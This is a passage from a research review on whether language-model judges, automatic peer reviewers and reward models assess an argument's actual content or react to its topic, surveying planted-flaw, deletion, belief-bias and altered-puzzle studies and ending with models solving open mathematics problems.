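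The confound can also hide good judgement. A judge that follows arguments well but favours polished, model-like prose will overrate many of the weak critiques, so its ranking error will be high. Someone looking only at the error might conclude that the judge had failed to follow the arguments.

LMCA's seven scores also don't record whether a critique is a stock reply. An expert could add this with fairly little work by marking the worthless critiques that would be good objections to a more typical position on the same topic. The failed Aunt Dahlia critique would get this mark. If judges overrated the marked critiques more than unmarked ones of similar length and authorship, that would be good evidence that the judges were responding to the topic.

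## Whether judges react when an argument is altered or removed

A judge can agree with experts by relying on length or authorship, so a more direct test is to alter the text and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers can insert a flaw into an argument or delete part of the input, such as the question that a solution is supposed to answer. A judge that reaches the same verdict without the question either wasn't using it or could infer it from the rest of the input.

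A judge that ignores an inserted flaw isn't necessarily responding to the topic. It may have read the argument and failed to spot the flaw, or it may have spotted the flaw and let it pass. Two further tests would help to tell these apart:

| Why the judge ignores the flaw | If asked directly to find a flaw | If the topic changes and the flaw stays |
|---|---|---|
| It responds to the topic | It gives a stock objection | Its verdict changes |
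| It can't detect the flaw | It misses the flaw | Its verdict stays the same |
| It is lenient | It finds the flaw | Its verdict stays the same |

The direct question shows whether a judge is lenient. Only the second half of the two-way test, changing the topic, distinguishes a judge that responds to the topic from one that reads the argument carefully but isn't good at finding errors. Almost none of the studies below change the topic.

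### Breaking the logic of a paper

Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, inserted flaws into research papers and gave the altered papers to language models that write peer reviews. They treat a paper's logic as a chain in which the method produces results, the results support conclusions, and the conclusions support the main finding. Judging the method takes outside knowledge, but a reviewer can check the later links from the paper alone.

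They had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, break the chain in one of three places:

- *Finding*: the edit overstates the main finding, for example by turning a correlation into a cause or dropping a condition. A speech model that beat text-only systems and earlier speech models now beats "all existing models".
- *Conclusion*: the edit adds a result that the experiments never produced. A paper that reported a 5% gain in accuracy now also mentions a gain of 7%.
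- *Result*: the edit weakens or reverses a result and leaves the conclusions as they were. In one paper, a consistency score of 0.907 becomes 0.807.

The edits produced 391 flawed versions of 133 papers accepted by major AI conferences. Three researchers checked a sample and judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, although they agreed with each other only weakly on this question.

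The study also has 540 control versions whose edits don't change the science. The edits switch sentences between active and passive voice, swap American and British spelling, add small language errors, or rearrange the layout. Like the rewording check on the fine-tuned Qwen judge, these controls show how much the output changes after unimportant edits.

Dycke and Gurevych tested twelve automatic reviewers. Nine were general models, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, prompted to write a review, in some cases with the conference's guidelines. One was a system of several cooperating agents, and two were models fine-tuned on peer reviews. The researchers compared the review of each altered paper with the review of the original by the number of soundness-related aspects discussed, the share of positive statements, and the overall score. A reviewer that noticed the flaws should discuss soundness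 more, praise less and give lower scores, and these changes should be larger than the ones after control edits.

None of the twelve reviewers showed a significant difference on any of the three measures. The differences were also small. To rank the reviewers, Dycke and Gurevych calculated

$$
z = \frac{|E_{\text{flaw}} - E_{\text{control}}|}{\sigma_{\text{control}}}
$$

for each measure and averaged the three. Here $E$ is the average change in the review and $\sigma_{\text{control}}$ is the spread of the changes after control edits. The highest $z$ was 0.126, so a broken argument shifted that reviewer's output by about an eighth of the spread that trivial edits caused.

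To check that their measures could detect anything, the researchers built an artificial reviewer that took an existing review, added a comment on the flaw and lowered the score. It had a $z$ of 1.702 and differed significantly on all three measures. The method therefore works for a reviewer that reports every flaw, but it is much less informative about one that reports only a few. If $z$ scales roughly with the share of flaws reported, a reviewer that reported one in ten would get about 0.17, which is not far above the real reviewers, so the lack of a significant effect doesn't rule out occasional detection.

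The control edits changed the reviews a lot. Only 27% to 57% of all the statements in the original and control reviews appeared in both, depending on the reviewer. So the reviewers weren't producing one fixed review per topic. They may still have drawn a different handful of criticisms each time from a stock that suits most papers in the area, but poor error detection would give the same results.

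Leniency could also explain why a judge doesn't react to a flawed argument. *FLAWS* (2025), a benchmark on locating errors in papers, describes an earlier study in which GPT-4 struggled to identify flaws in 13 papers when asked to review them but did better when asked to look for errors. People miss planted flaws too. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) describes an experiment at a large machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Missing a flaw is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer responded only to the topic.

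### Reviewers that do find flaws

The reviewers in that study used models from 2025 or earlier. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) tested 115 of the same papers on a reviewer that keeps a log of claims to check and uses it to decide which section to read next. Its reviews named the inserted error 27% of the time, compared with 2% to 21% for the other systems tested. In some of the failures, the system had recorded the error in its log but left it out of the final review.

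Fang and colleagues measured only whether a review mentioned the error. They didn't repeat the comparison with reviews of the original papers, so some of the successes could be due to chance. For example, a review that made the stock criticism "The authors overstate their findings" about every paper might be credited with catching some of the edits to findings.

Lucky hits are less of a worry in Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, because most of the errors there are very specific, such as a flipped sign in an equation or percentages that add up to more than 100. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning. Each general model got either a one-sentence request for a referee report or 978 lines of instructions on what to check. The percentages of errors they found were:

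| System | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 81.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7 | 53.3 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7 with tools) | 28.8 | 61.0 | 34.4 | 73.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9 | 37.3 | 11.1 | 51.1 |

These results are strong evidence that automatic reviewers can detect flaws, and they show that a low detection rate is a poor measure of ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro found just over 10% of the errors in the machine learning papers with the short prompt and half of them with the long one. Claude Code had the same tools in both conditions, but on the astrophysics papers it wrote 21 Python scripts to check calculations when given the long prompt and none when given the short one, which simply asked for a referee report.

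Most systems achieved this while making few clearly false objections (fewer than 10% of their objections on clean copies of the papers), although their objections to the mathematics were much less reliable. Two reviewers built by fine-tuning small open models found less than 3% of the errors, even in machine learning, the field they were trained on. Weak models may therefore account for part of Dycke and Gurevych's result. The kinds of error also differ between the studies, and Dycke and Gurevych argue that many planted errors test recall more than reasoning. For example, a model can spot a mistake in a famous formula by remembering the formula.

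With the long prompt, GPT-5.5 found 58% of citation errors in machine learning papers and 18% in astrophysics papers. Zubeldia and colleagues think that models know the machine learning literature better and can notice, for instance, that a paper credits a well-known method to the wrong source. This is topic sensitivity in a sense, but the model is using its knowledge of the topic to check what the paper says. A topic-swapped control therefore has to use flaws that a reader can find without such knowledge, such as Dycke and Gurevych's broken links between results and conclusions. If a reviewer caught a false causal claim in papers on an obscure subject but missed the same error where the claim is widely believed, that would be decent evidence of topic-driven reviewing.

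Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were deletions. From one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the details of preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) and the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion. Whether a psychology study left out any measures is a standard question, so a review that went through the usual objections would have included it, but none of the systems' reviews did.

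However, one version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on the ten papers to catch 66 errors. Litvak didn't check how many of the comments were correct, and a reviewer that makes 70 comments per paper will probably catch some errors by chance.

### Choosing between a sound design and a flawed one

A judge can be asked to compare a sound argument with a flawed one instead of searching a long paper for the flaw. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 such pairs. Each pair contains a description of an experiment from a published machine learning paper and a copy with one methodological flaw added, such as giving one method more tuning than its rival. The descriptions are about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changes 2% of the text. The judge sees each pair in both orders and gets credit only if it picks the sound design both times.

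As with LMCA's pairs, a judge that responded only to the topic couldn't beat chance, which is 25% here. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. This probably underestimates its ability, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that a group of models had found easy, and their human checkers judged only about 86% of the items valid. The result is the clearest evidence so far that recent models respond to the content of an argument. However, a model might recognise the published design from memory. In at least one case, a model tried to recall the original paper, but it got the details wrong and chose the flawed version.

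One recurring kind of mistake, which Ebadian and colleagues call "convention as validity", comes close to topic-driven judging. A model preferred a flawed design partly because it "explicitly aligns with common practice in visual RL" (reinforcement learning from images). That practice was the flaw, although common practice in a field is a reasonable first guess at what is sound.

Many errors depended on the order. Claude Opus 4.6 was right about 66% of the time when each order was counted separately, but it was right in both orders only 43% of the time. When it got just one order right, its explanation for that choice correctly identified the planted flaw in 92% of cases. So it could detect these flaws, but it still chose the flawed design when the order changed. In another example, a model wrote that excluding certain failures from the results "raises a red flag", then praised the same exclusion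 when the designs were in the other order. The model applied a different standard each time even though the flaw and the topic were the same, so neither poor detection nor a fixed response to the topic explains this well.

### Standards that change between comparisons

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, studied this instability across 650 questions. They collected six answers to each question and had a judge compare all 15 pairs in both orders. They then calculated the share of pairs on which the judge's preference changed with the order, and the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for the whole set to form a consistent ranking. For example, if a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those preferences would have to change.

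Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, gave contradictory verdicts on 7% of pairs when the six answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when all six came from the same model and were close in quality. Graduate students disagreed on 33% of the close pairs, but that figure isn't directly comparable because different students judged the two orders, so it measures disagreement between people.

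Feng and colleagues suspect that judges pick their criteria to suit the two answers they are comparing, rather than deciding what a good answer to the question would be. They call this "situational preference". As a remedy, they had the judge write one rubric per question and use it for every pair. This reduced the first measure by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%.

The improvement supports their explanation, but not conclusively, because writing a rubric also makes the judge think about the question first, and they found that more reasoning helps too. Comparing a fixed rubric with one the judge writes anew for each pair would isolate the effect of a fixed standard. Most of the inconsistency remained either way.

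A rubric written for a question, without a particular answer in view, can also lead judges to respond to the topic, because it can only list what good answers to such questions usually contain. For critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument, a judge might well write that a good critique should find the hidden "ought" in the premises. It would then consistently reward the failed critique, in both orders. LMCA's rubric avoids this by scoring how much a critique damages the specific position, without listing the expected objections.

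### Classifiers that never saw the premise

Deletion tests have a longer history in language research, and they have overturned some impressive results. In natural language inference, a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. In 2018, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right about 67% of the time on a popular dataset, compared with about a third for guessing, because the people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues, such as often using words like "nobody" when asked for a contradiction.

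The argument reasoning comprehension task had the same weakness. Each item has a claim, a reason for it, and two possible assumptions, only one of which lets the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct assumption is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the incorrect one is that they all do. BERT, a language model from 2018, reached 77% on the task, only three points below untrained people.

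In 2019, Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao found that BERT could score 71% from the two assumptions alone, without seeing the claim or the reason, because words such as "not" often indicated the correct answer. They then added a second version of each item, with the claim negated and the correct answer switched, so that no word in the assumptions could indicate which was right. BERT's performance fell to about chance. The added versions test whether a model responds to the specific argument, since they keep the topic and nearly all the words but reverse which assumption is correct.

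Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, found a related shortcut in models that identify argumentative sentences. They trained BERT and three similar models on 17 datasets. When a model was tested on the dataset it had trained on, the best scores averaged 0.79 on macro F1, which weights both labels equally. On other datasets, 97% of results were below that average, and 62% were below 0.65.

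They also removed function words, connectives such as "because" and "therefore", and punctuation, which eliminated about half of each sentence. "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The shortened sentence still shows the topic but barely shows whether it argues for anything. Even so, the scores of BERT and two of the other models on unfamiliar datasets fell by 0.02 or less. The score of the fourth model, whose earlier training was meant to teach it argument structure, fell by 0.05.

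This is direct evidence that these classifiers rely on topic words. It doesn't apply directly to model judges, because the classifiers are small models from around 2019 with a much simpler task that didn't require deciding whether an argument was good. Feger and colleagues also point out that the datasets define "argument" differently, which would lower scores on unfamiliar datasets even for a model that used no shortcuts.

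### Reward models without the question

A *reward model* is trained to score outputs. Developers usually use the scores to train another model to produce high-scoring outputs, but can also use them to pick the best of several answers. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined reward models that estimate the probability that a solution to a maths problem is correct. They deleted the question, replaced it with a different one, or changed the numbers in it. In other tests, they kept the question and cut the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

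They looked in most detail at a small reward model from the Skywork family. Deleting the question generally changed its scores less than the other alterations did. Removing all the working had a large effect, and so did changing the numbers in the question, especially for school-level word problems. They conclude that reward models mostly measure whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the problem it is meant to solve.

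They also tested whether the reward models could still choose well. A language model wrote several solutions to each problem, the reward model picked one, and the researchers counted how often the pick was right. These are the average percentages over four sets of maths problems:

| What the reward model saw | Skywork 1.5B, choosing from 16 | Llama 8B, choosing from 8 |
|---|---|---|
| (No reward model, one solution) | 64.4 | 24.8 |
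| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Solution without the question | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| Solution with a different question | 65.4 | 24.0 |
| Question, first half of solution missing | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Question, second half of solution missing | 64.6 | 32.6 |

Deleting the question reduced Skywork's gain by only 0.4 points, but the full gain was only 2.1 points, so the test had little room to show an effect. The Llama reward model, which chose among a weaker model's solutions, added 10.4 points with the question and 3.0 fewer without it. That loss is at least as large as the loss from cutting half of the solution. The claim that questions matter little is therefore weaker for Llama than for Skywork.

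With the wrong question, the Llama model's choices were slightly worse than using no reward model at all. The model must have been comparing the question with the solution, or the wrong question couldn't have hurt so much. Swapping the question is the closest that Xu and colleagues come to changing the topic, but it isn't the control in the two-way test, because a solution to a different problem is also a wrong solution, and a careful judge should react to that. Changing the numbers has the same problem. If a question asks about 12 apples instead of 7, the old solution is usually no longer right, so a large change in score may mean that the reward model is working correctly. It is hard to tell, because Xu and colleagues measured the size of the changes and ignored their direction.

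Deleting the question also matters less in maths than in most subjects. A solution tends to repeat the numbers in the question, and a reader can follow the algebra and find a mistake without knowing what the question was. Both the problem and each step have known right answers. A critique in philosophy is harder to judge on its own. A reader can't tell from Bob's objection about infinite utilities, for example, whether it applies to what Alice wrote.

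That makes deletion a potentially stronger test for critiques than for maths. A researcher could remove the positions from LMCA, have a judge score the critiques alone, and measure how much of its agreement with the experts remains. If most of the agreement remained, the judge would be relying on features of the critiques, such as their style or how familiar the objection is. A better version would replace each position with another on the same topic that the critique doesn't fit, since a critique with no position is strange to score.

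## Tests with believable conclusions and altered puzzles

Research papers and philosophical critiques are hard to use as tests because even experts disagree about how serious a flaw is. Logic problems and puzzles have answers that anyone can check, and researchers can choose ones where relying on background knowledge leads a model to the wrong answer.

### Valid arguments for false conclusions

A syllogism is a short argument with two premises and a conclusion, each relating two categories. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, use examples like these:

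- All canines are cats. All canines are dogs. So some dogs are cats.
- No dogs are cats. No canines are cats. So some dogs are canines.

The argument concluding that some dogs are cats is valid. Its first premise is absurd, but if every canine were both a cat and a dog, some dogs would have to be cats, assuming that canines exist, as is usual with syllogisms. The argument concluding that some dogs are canines is invalid, although every statement in it is true. Replacing "canines" with "birds" keeps the premises true but leads to the false conclusion that some dogs are birds.

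In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time when the conclusion was believable. This is a *content effect*, also called belief bias, in which the believability of a conclusion affects whether people judge the argument valid.

Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave newly written problems to people and to models of the time, such as GPT-3.5. On syllogisms, the people and all the models were more accurate when a conclusion's believability matched its validity. Both groups erred mainly by accepting believable conclusions regardless of the logic. When nonsense words replaced the categories, people and models slightly favoured answering "valid", but their answers still depended partly on the structure of the argument.

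The same study also used the Wason selection task. A person sees four cards showing D, F, 3 and 7, and has to choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is D and 7, since a D behind the 7 would break the rule, but most people pick 3 instead of 7. They do much better when the cards stand for customers in a bar and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Several of the models also did better with realistic rules. This is a form of topic sensitivity, because the subject changes while the structure stays the same, but it may only mean that the models had seen more rules about real life than about letters and numbers.

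### Measuring the bias

Bertolazzi and colleagues tested newer models on 1,280 syllogisms built from ten sets of related categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines. These are the percentages that Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, got right when it answered without writing out any reasoning:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syllogism | 100.0 | 60.9 |
| Invalid syllogism | 67.5 | 98.0 |

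The content effect is the model's average accuracy when belief and logic agree, minus its average accuracy when they conflict:

$$
\frac{1.000 + 0.980}{2} - \frac{0.609 + 0.675}{2} = 0.348
$$

A score of 1 would mean that believability alone decided the verdict, and 0 would mean that it had no effect.

In the same table, when conclusions were believable, the model called 100% of the valid syllogisms valid and 32.5% of the invalid ones, a difference of 67.5 points. When conclusions were unbelievable, the difference was about 59 points. On average, validity raised the rate of "valid" verdicts by about 63 points and believability raised it by 35, so the model was clearly biased but responded more to logic than to believability.

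The believable and unbelievable syllogisms are about the same animals, so a judge that responded only to the topic would give the same verdict on all of them. Its content effect and its argument sensitivity would both be zero, so a low content effect doesn't show that a judge responds to the argument. Tests of belief bias are therefore mainly useful for ruling out one rival explanation when a judge doesn't respond to an argument's content.

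When Qwen2.5-32B wrote out its reasoning first, its content effect fell to 0.096 and its accuracy rose from 81.6% to 94.6%. For Qwen3-14B, a newer and smaller model, the content effect fell from 0.213 to 0.014. Extra reasoning hardly helped on LMCA, perhaps partly because philosophical critiques lack the set procedure that syllogisms have.

### Validity and truth inside the model

As a model processes a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Bertolazzi and colleagues used these to look for the source of the bias. They recorded the activations just before the model gave its verdict on each syllogism, then averaged them separately for the syllogisms it called valid and those it called invalid. The difference between the averages gives a direction:

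$$
v_{\text{validity}} = \mu_{\text{called valid}} - \mu_{\text{called invalid}}
$$

They found a plausibility direction in the same way, from single statements that the model called true or false. In both cases they sorted the examples by the model's answers, correct or not.

Researchers can test whether a direction affects a model's answers by *steering* the model, which means adding the direction to its activations or subtracting it. In some of the later layers, steering along the validity direction flipped nearly all the validity verdicts, and steering along the plausibility direction flipped nearly all the true-or-false verdicts. Adding the plausibility direction could also make a model call an invalid syllogism valid, and adding the validity direction could make it call a false statement true.

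The validity and plausibility directions were similar, with a cosine similarity of roughly 0.5 to 0.64 in the two main models (1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones). For comparison, the validity direction's similarity to directions for two other concepts, including whether a request is harmful, was between −0.17 and 0.13. Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, content effects tended to be larger when validity and plausibility overlapped more. Some of the overlap may arise because people often use "valid" in conversation to mean "true" or "reasonable".

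To reduce the bias, the researchers subtracted the average activations during the true-or-false task from those during the validity task, and added 1.5 times the difference to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. They tried this at different layers and picked the one that worked best. In Qwen2.5-32B, the content effect fell from 0.348 to 0.072, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. Those figures imply that accuracy rose from about 64% to 79% where belief and logic conflict, and fell from about 99% to 86% where they agree.

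Bertolazzi and colleagues report a bigger gain for Qwen3-14B, from 86.54% to 96.70%. However, they give the same 96.70% accuracy for that model with written reasoning, so one of the figures may be a copying error. The drop in its content effect, from 0.213 to 0.043, doesn't have this problem.

Written reasoning reduced the bias without making the two directions any less similar, and the study doesn't explain how. It also doesn't show why models confuse validity with truth. The researchers guess that most valid arguments in the training text also have true premises, so there are few examples of one without the other. Stock replies could have a similar cause. If writers mostly raise an objection where it fits, the training text contains few examples of the same objection failing.

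### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles to make the answer obvious. They call the altered versions "unpuzzles". One original puzzle has an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The solver must work out whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

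They can't. Each meeting leaves the difference between any two colours unchanged or changes it by 3. For all the chameleons to match, two of the colours must fall to zero, so the difference between those two must also be zero. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and steps of 3 can't bring any of them to zero.

The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one, and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that this was possible, but it adapted the argument for the original puzzle and never mentioned the obvious pairing. It showed that the obstacle in that argument was gone, which doesn't prove that the chameleons can all match.

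A model might fail an unpuzzle because it can't do the reasoning. To check this, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of the unpuzzles to new settings. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. The solution is the same. If a model fails with the chameleons but succeeds with the football fans, the familiar text probably caused the failure.

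This comes close to the two-way test with puzzles in place of arguments. Turning a puzzle into an unpuzzle keeps the topic and changes the reasoning needed, while moving it to a new setting does the reverse. The percentages below are for the 64 problems, from August 2025:

| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
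| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

All nine models in this test did better in the new setting than on the familiar unpuzzle. OpenAI's o3 was the only one that did no worse on the unpuzzles than on the originals. On the full set of 97, however, its score fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, which was still the smallest drop of any model.

Models wrote the new versions and the researchers then checked and edited them, so the new wording may have been clearer as well as less familiar. Rewording the unpuzzles without changing the setting would show how much of the gain came from clarity.

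The wrong answers are more direct evidence of recall. Four people read the solutions to all 97 unpuzzles and counted how often a model reached a wrong answer by repeating the original solution almost exactly. Among the eight models that showed enough of their reasoning, the count ranged from 14 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 40 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It was 20 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 22 for o1. Other solutions reused only an assumption or a step from the original. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 unpuzzles wrong, and 30 of those solutions contained something from the original puzzle.

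### One changed condition

In *Recitation over Reasoning* (April 2025), Yan, Xu and colleagues found even larger drops. They collected 158 simple problems in Chinese, mostly at elementary school level, and changed a key condition in each. In one original, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, and the question is when they will meet. In the altered version, they drive away from each other, so they never meet. o1's score fell from 86.1% on the originals to 29.9% on the altered problems, and DeepSeek-R1's fell from 86.5% to 22.7%.

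The models may have treated the changes as typing errors and answered the question the user seemed to mean. To test this, the researchers added an instruction saying that the problems were correct and should be taken literally. This raised o1's score on the altered problems to 41.0% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26.3%, but across all the models the average drop shrank only from 52 points to 47. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%. The researchers found that models often interpreted wording too strictly. When asked whether a game was fair, for example, a model might question the definition of fairness and not give a clear answer.

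Yan and colleagues didn't move the altered problems to new settings, so their results separate recall from difficulty less clearly than the unpuzzle results do. For example, 32 of the text problems have no solution, and a model may fail them because it tends not to reject questions. But this can't explain the whole drop in scores, because failing all 32 would lower a score by only about 20 points.

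*PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, October 2025) reported similar failures on 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. The leading models solved nearly all the originals, but on the variants o3 scored 59.7%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and GPT-4o 29.5%.

One of the variants has an ant at each corner of a triangle. In the usual puzzle, each ant picks a direction at random, and the chance that at least two collide is 3/4. In the variant, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", so they all go the same way and never collide. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. One model noted the odd phrase and said it was reading it as "randomly pick a direction", which restores the usual puzzle. Since the original phrase is strange English, this might be a reasonable correction, and it isn't the best evidence that the model failed to read.

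The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning helps. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, o3 solved 48 variants that GPT-4o missed, while GPT-4o solved only 3 that o3 missed, but these models differ in more than how long they reason. Yan and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without long reasoning, and it scored about the same on the altered problems either way (25.1% and 26.8%).

### Riddles without a trick

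*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) covers the most recent models in these puzzle studies. It removed the trick from 30 popular riddles. In one riddle, a cowboy arrives on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse's name. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, so the answer is simply that Monday comes three days after Friday.

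They gave each riddle to nine models ten times, and also tested 100 adults, each of whom answered six riddles. These are some of the results:

| | Original riddle (% correct) | Altered riddle (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8 | 91.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.1 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8 | 30.1 |
| Average of nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 |

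(The figures for individual models are statistical estimates that allow for some riddles being harder than others.)

In 90.8% of their errors on the altered riddles, the models used wordplay or some other inventive reading where a literal one would do. This is somewhat reasonable, since a question ending in "How is that possible?" suggests a catch, and the researchers allowed for it by accepting some inventive answers that made sense. But people who saw the same wording got four out of five altered riddles right.

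The researchers tested which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking for the rest. The better a model completed a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely to solve the altered version. This is good evidence that recall caused some of the errors, because a riddle that was merely difficult should have been hard in both versions.

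A model can memorise a riddle without making this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43% of the riddles nearly word for word, the same share as Claude Opus 4.6, but it used an inventive reading on only about 3% of the altered riddles, compared with 78% for Opus 4.6. The study doesn't explain the difference.

Fascendini and colleagues report that they ran none of the models in a thinking mode and prompted them for an answer with a one-sentence explanation. The low scores therefore apply to quick answers, and may not apply to the same models when they have time to reason, or to newer models.

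### Sentence patterns tied to a subject

Familiar phrasing can trigger an answer even when it doesn't come from a famous puzzle. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "France" to "Where is Paris located?" and also to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense but has the same sequence of parts of speech.

The researchers produced this kind of link on purpose by further training OLMo-2, a family of open models, on facts from Wikipedia. In the training data, each type of fact, such as which country a place is in or what genre a work belongs to, had its own sentence pattern. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 94% of the facts correctly in their usual pattern. When the researchers replaced key words with their opposites, it still gave the same completions 93% of the time. But when they kept a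 fact's meaning and used the pattern of another type of fact, accuracy fell to 40%. So the model relied far more on the sentence pattern than on the words that were replaced.

The nonsense example is striking but atypical. When random words filled the usual pattern, that model gave the expected answer only 13% of the time.

The evidence from models without this special training is weaker. When judging whether a post is positive or negative, OLMo-2-7B dropped from 85% to 48% if the prompt used a pattern from another task. For Llama-4-Maverick, the result depended on the task and on which words the researchers had changed. The pattern made almost no difference to it when the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers also report signs of the problem in GPT-4o. All these results date from September 2025, and according to Zewe's article on the study for MIT News,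 the researchers had not yet looked at reasoning models.

This complicates the topic-swapping half of the two-way test. Changing "ought" to "will" in the Aunt Dahlia argument leaves the other words unchanged, including "everything she believes is true". If a model associates that phrasing with the is-ought debate, it may still look for a hidden moral premise in an argument about the future. A better test would also reword the argument and use a reworded version on the original topic as the baseline.

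### From puzzles to arguments

The unpuzzle method also applies fairly directly to arguments. Alice's defence of utilitarianism becomes something like an unpuzzle when she restricts her claim to finite cases, because this small change makes the famous objection about infinite utilities irrelevant. A researcher could write a parallel argument on a less familiar subject, with the same restriction and the same misplaced objection. If a judge overrated the objection only in the familiar case, that would suggest the topic was the cause.

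Arguments have no answer key, but a test would have fairly clear answers if it used only cases like Alice's, where the objection plainly misses the claim. Such a test would leave out cases where experts disagree about how much an objection matters, which is often what people most want a judge to assess.

The tests of validity carry over less well to everyday arguments, most of which aren't formally valid because they leave out premises that the reader can supply. "Socrates is human, so he is mortal" needs the premise that all humans are mortal, and a judge that rejected it for omitting that premise would reject most good essays too. The judge has to fill such gaps with background beliefs. In the syllogism tests, it is instructed not to do this, so any influence of belief on its verdict is a mistake.

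The failure rates can't be applied to arguments either. Researchers chose these puzzles because they are famous, and most arguments don't have a near-identical version that appears all over the internet with a solution. So the Opus 4.6 result doesn't mean that 70% of the model's verdicts on arguments are driven by topic. Stock replies also come in more wordings than puzzle solutions and fit more positions, so a model might use them less mechanically but more widely.

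Judging is also a different task from solving. The models in these studies had to come up with the old solution themselves, whereas a judge may only have to recognise the stock reply in a critique and approve it, which could make the error more likely. On the other hand, a critique makes specific claims that the judge can check against the position.

### Open problems that models have solved

Results in mathematics from 2026 show that models do more than repeat what they have read, although the altered puzzles might suggest otherwise. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems in a few months. One was the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved in November with internal Claude models.

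In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model solved 63% of the 372 in full and special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and only 78 are counterexamples. The training text can't have contained the solutions, because nobody had found them.

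These successes are compatible with the failures on puzzles. Researchers write altered puzzles so that a well-known solution exists but is wrong, whereas an open problem has no well-known solution for a model to repeat by mistake. The conditions also differ. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's results took about three hours of computing on its ChatGPT Pro service, while *The Riddle Riddle* asked for an answer and one sentence of explanation. The models that solved the open problems are also newer than those that failed the puzzles.

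Recall can also be part of original work. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer describes a trick he had used in several papers, which replaces one kind of geometric space with an object from another field. He was stunned to find the trick, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. He calls the solutions "deeply creative". A stock objection can be just as useful in a new debate if it fits the argument there.

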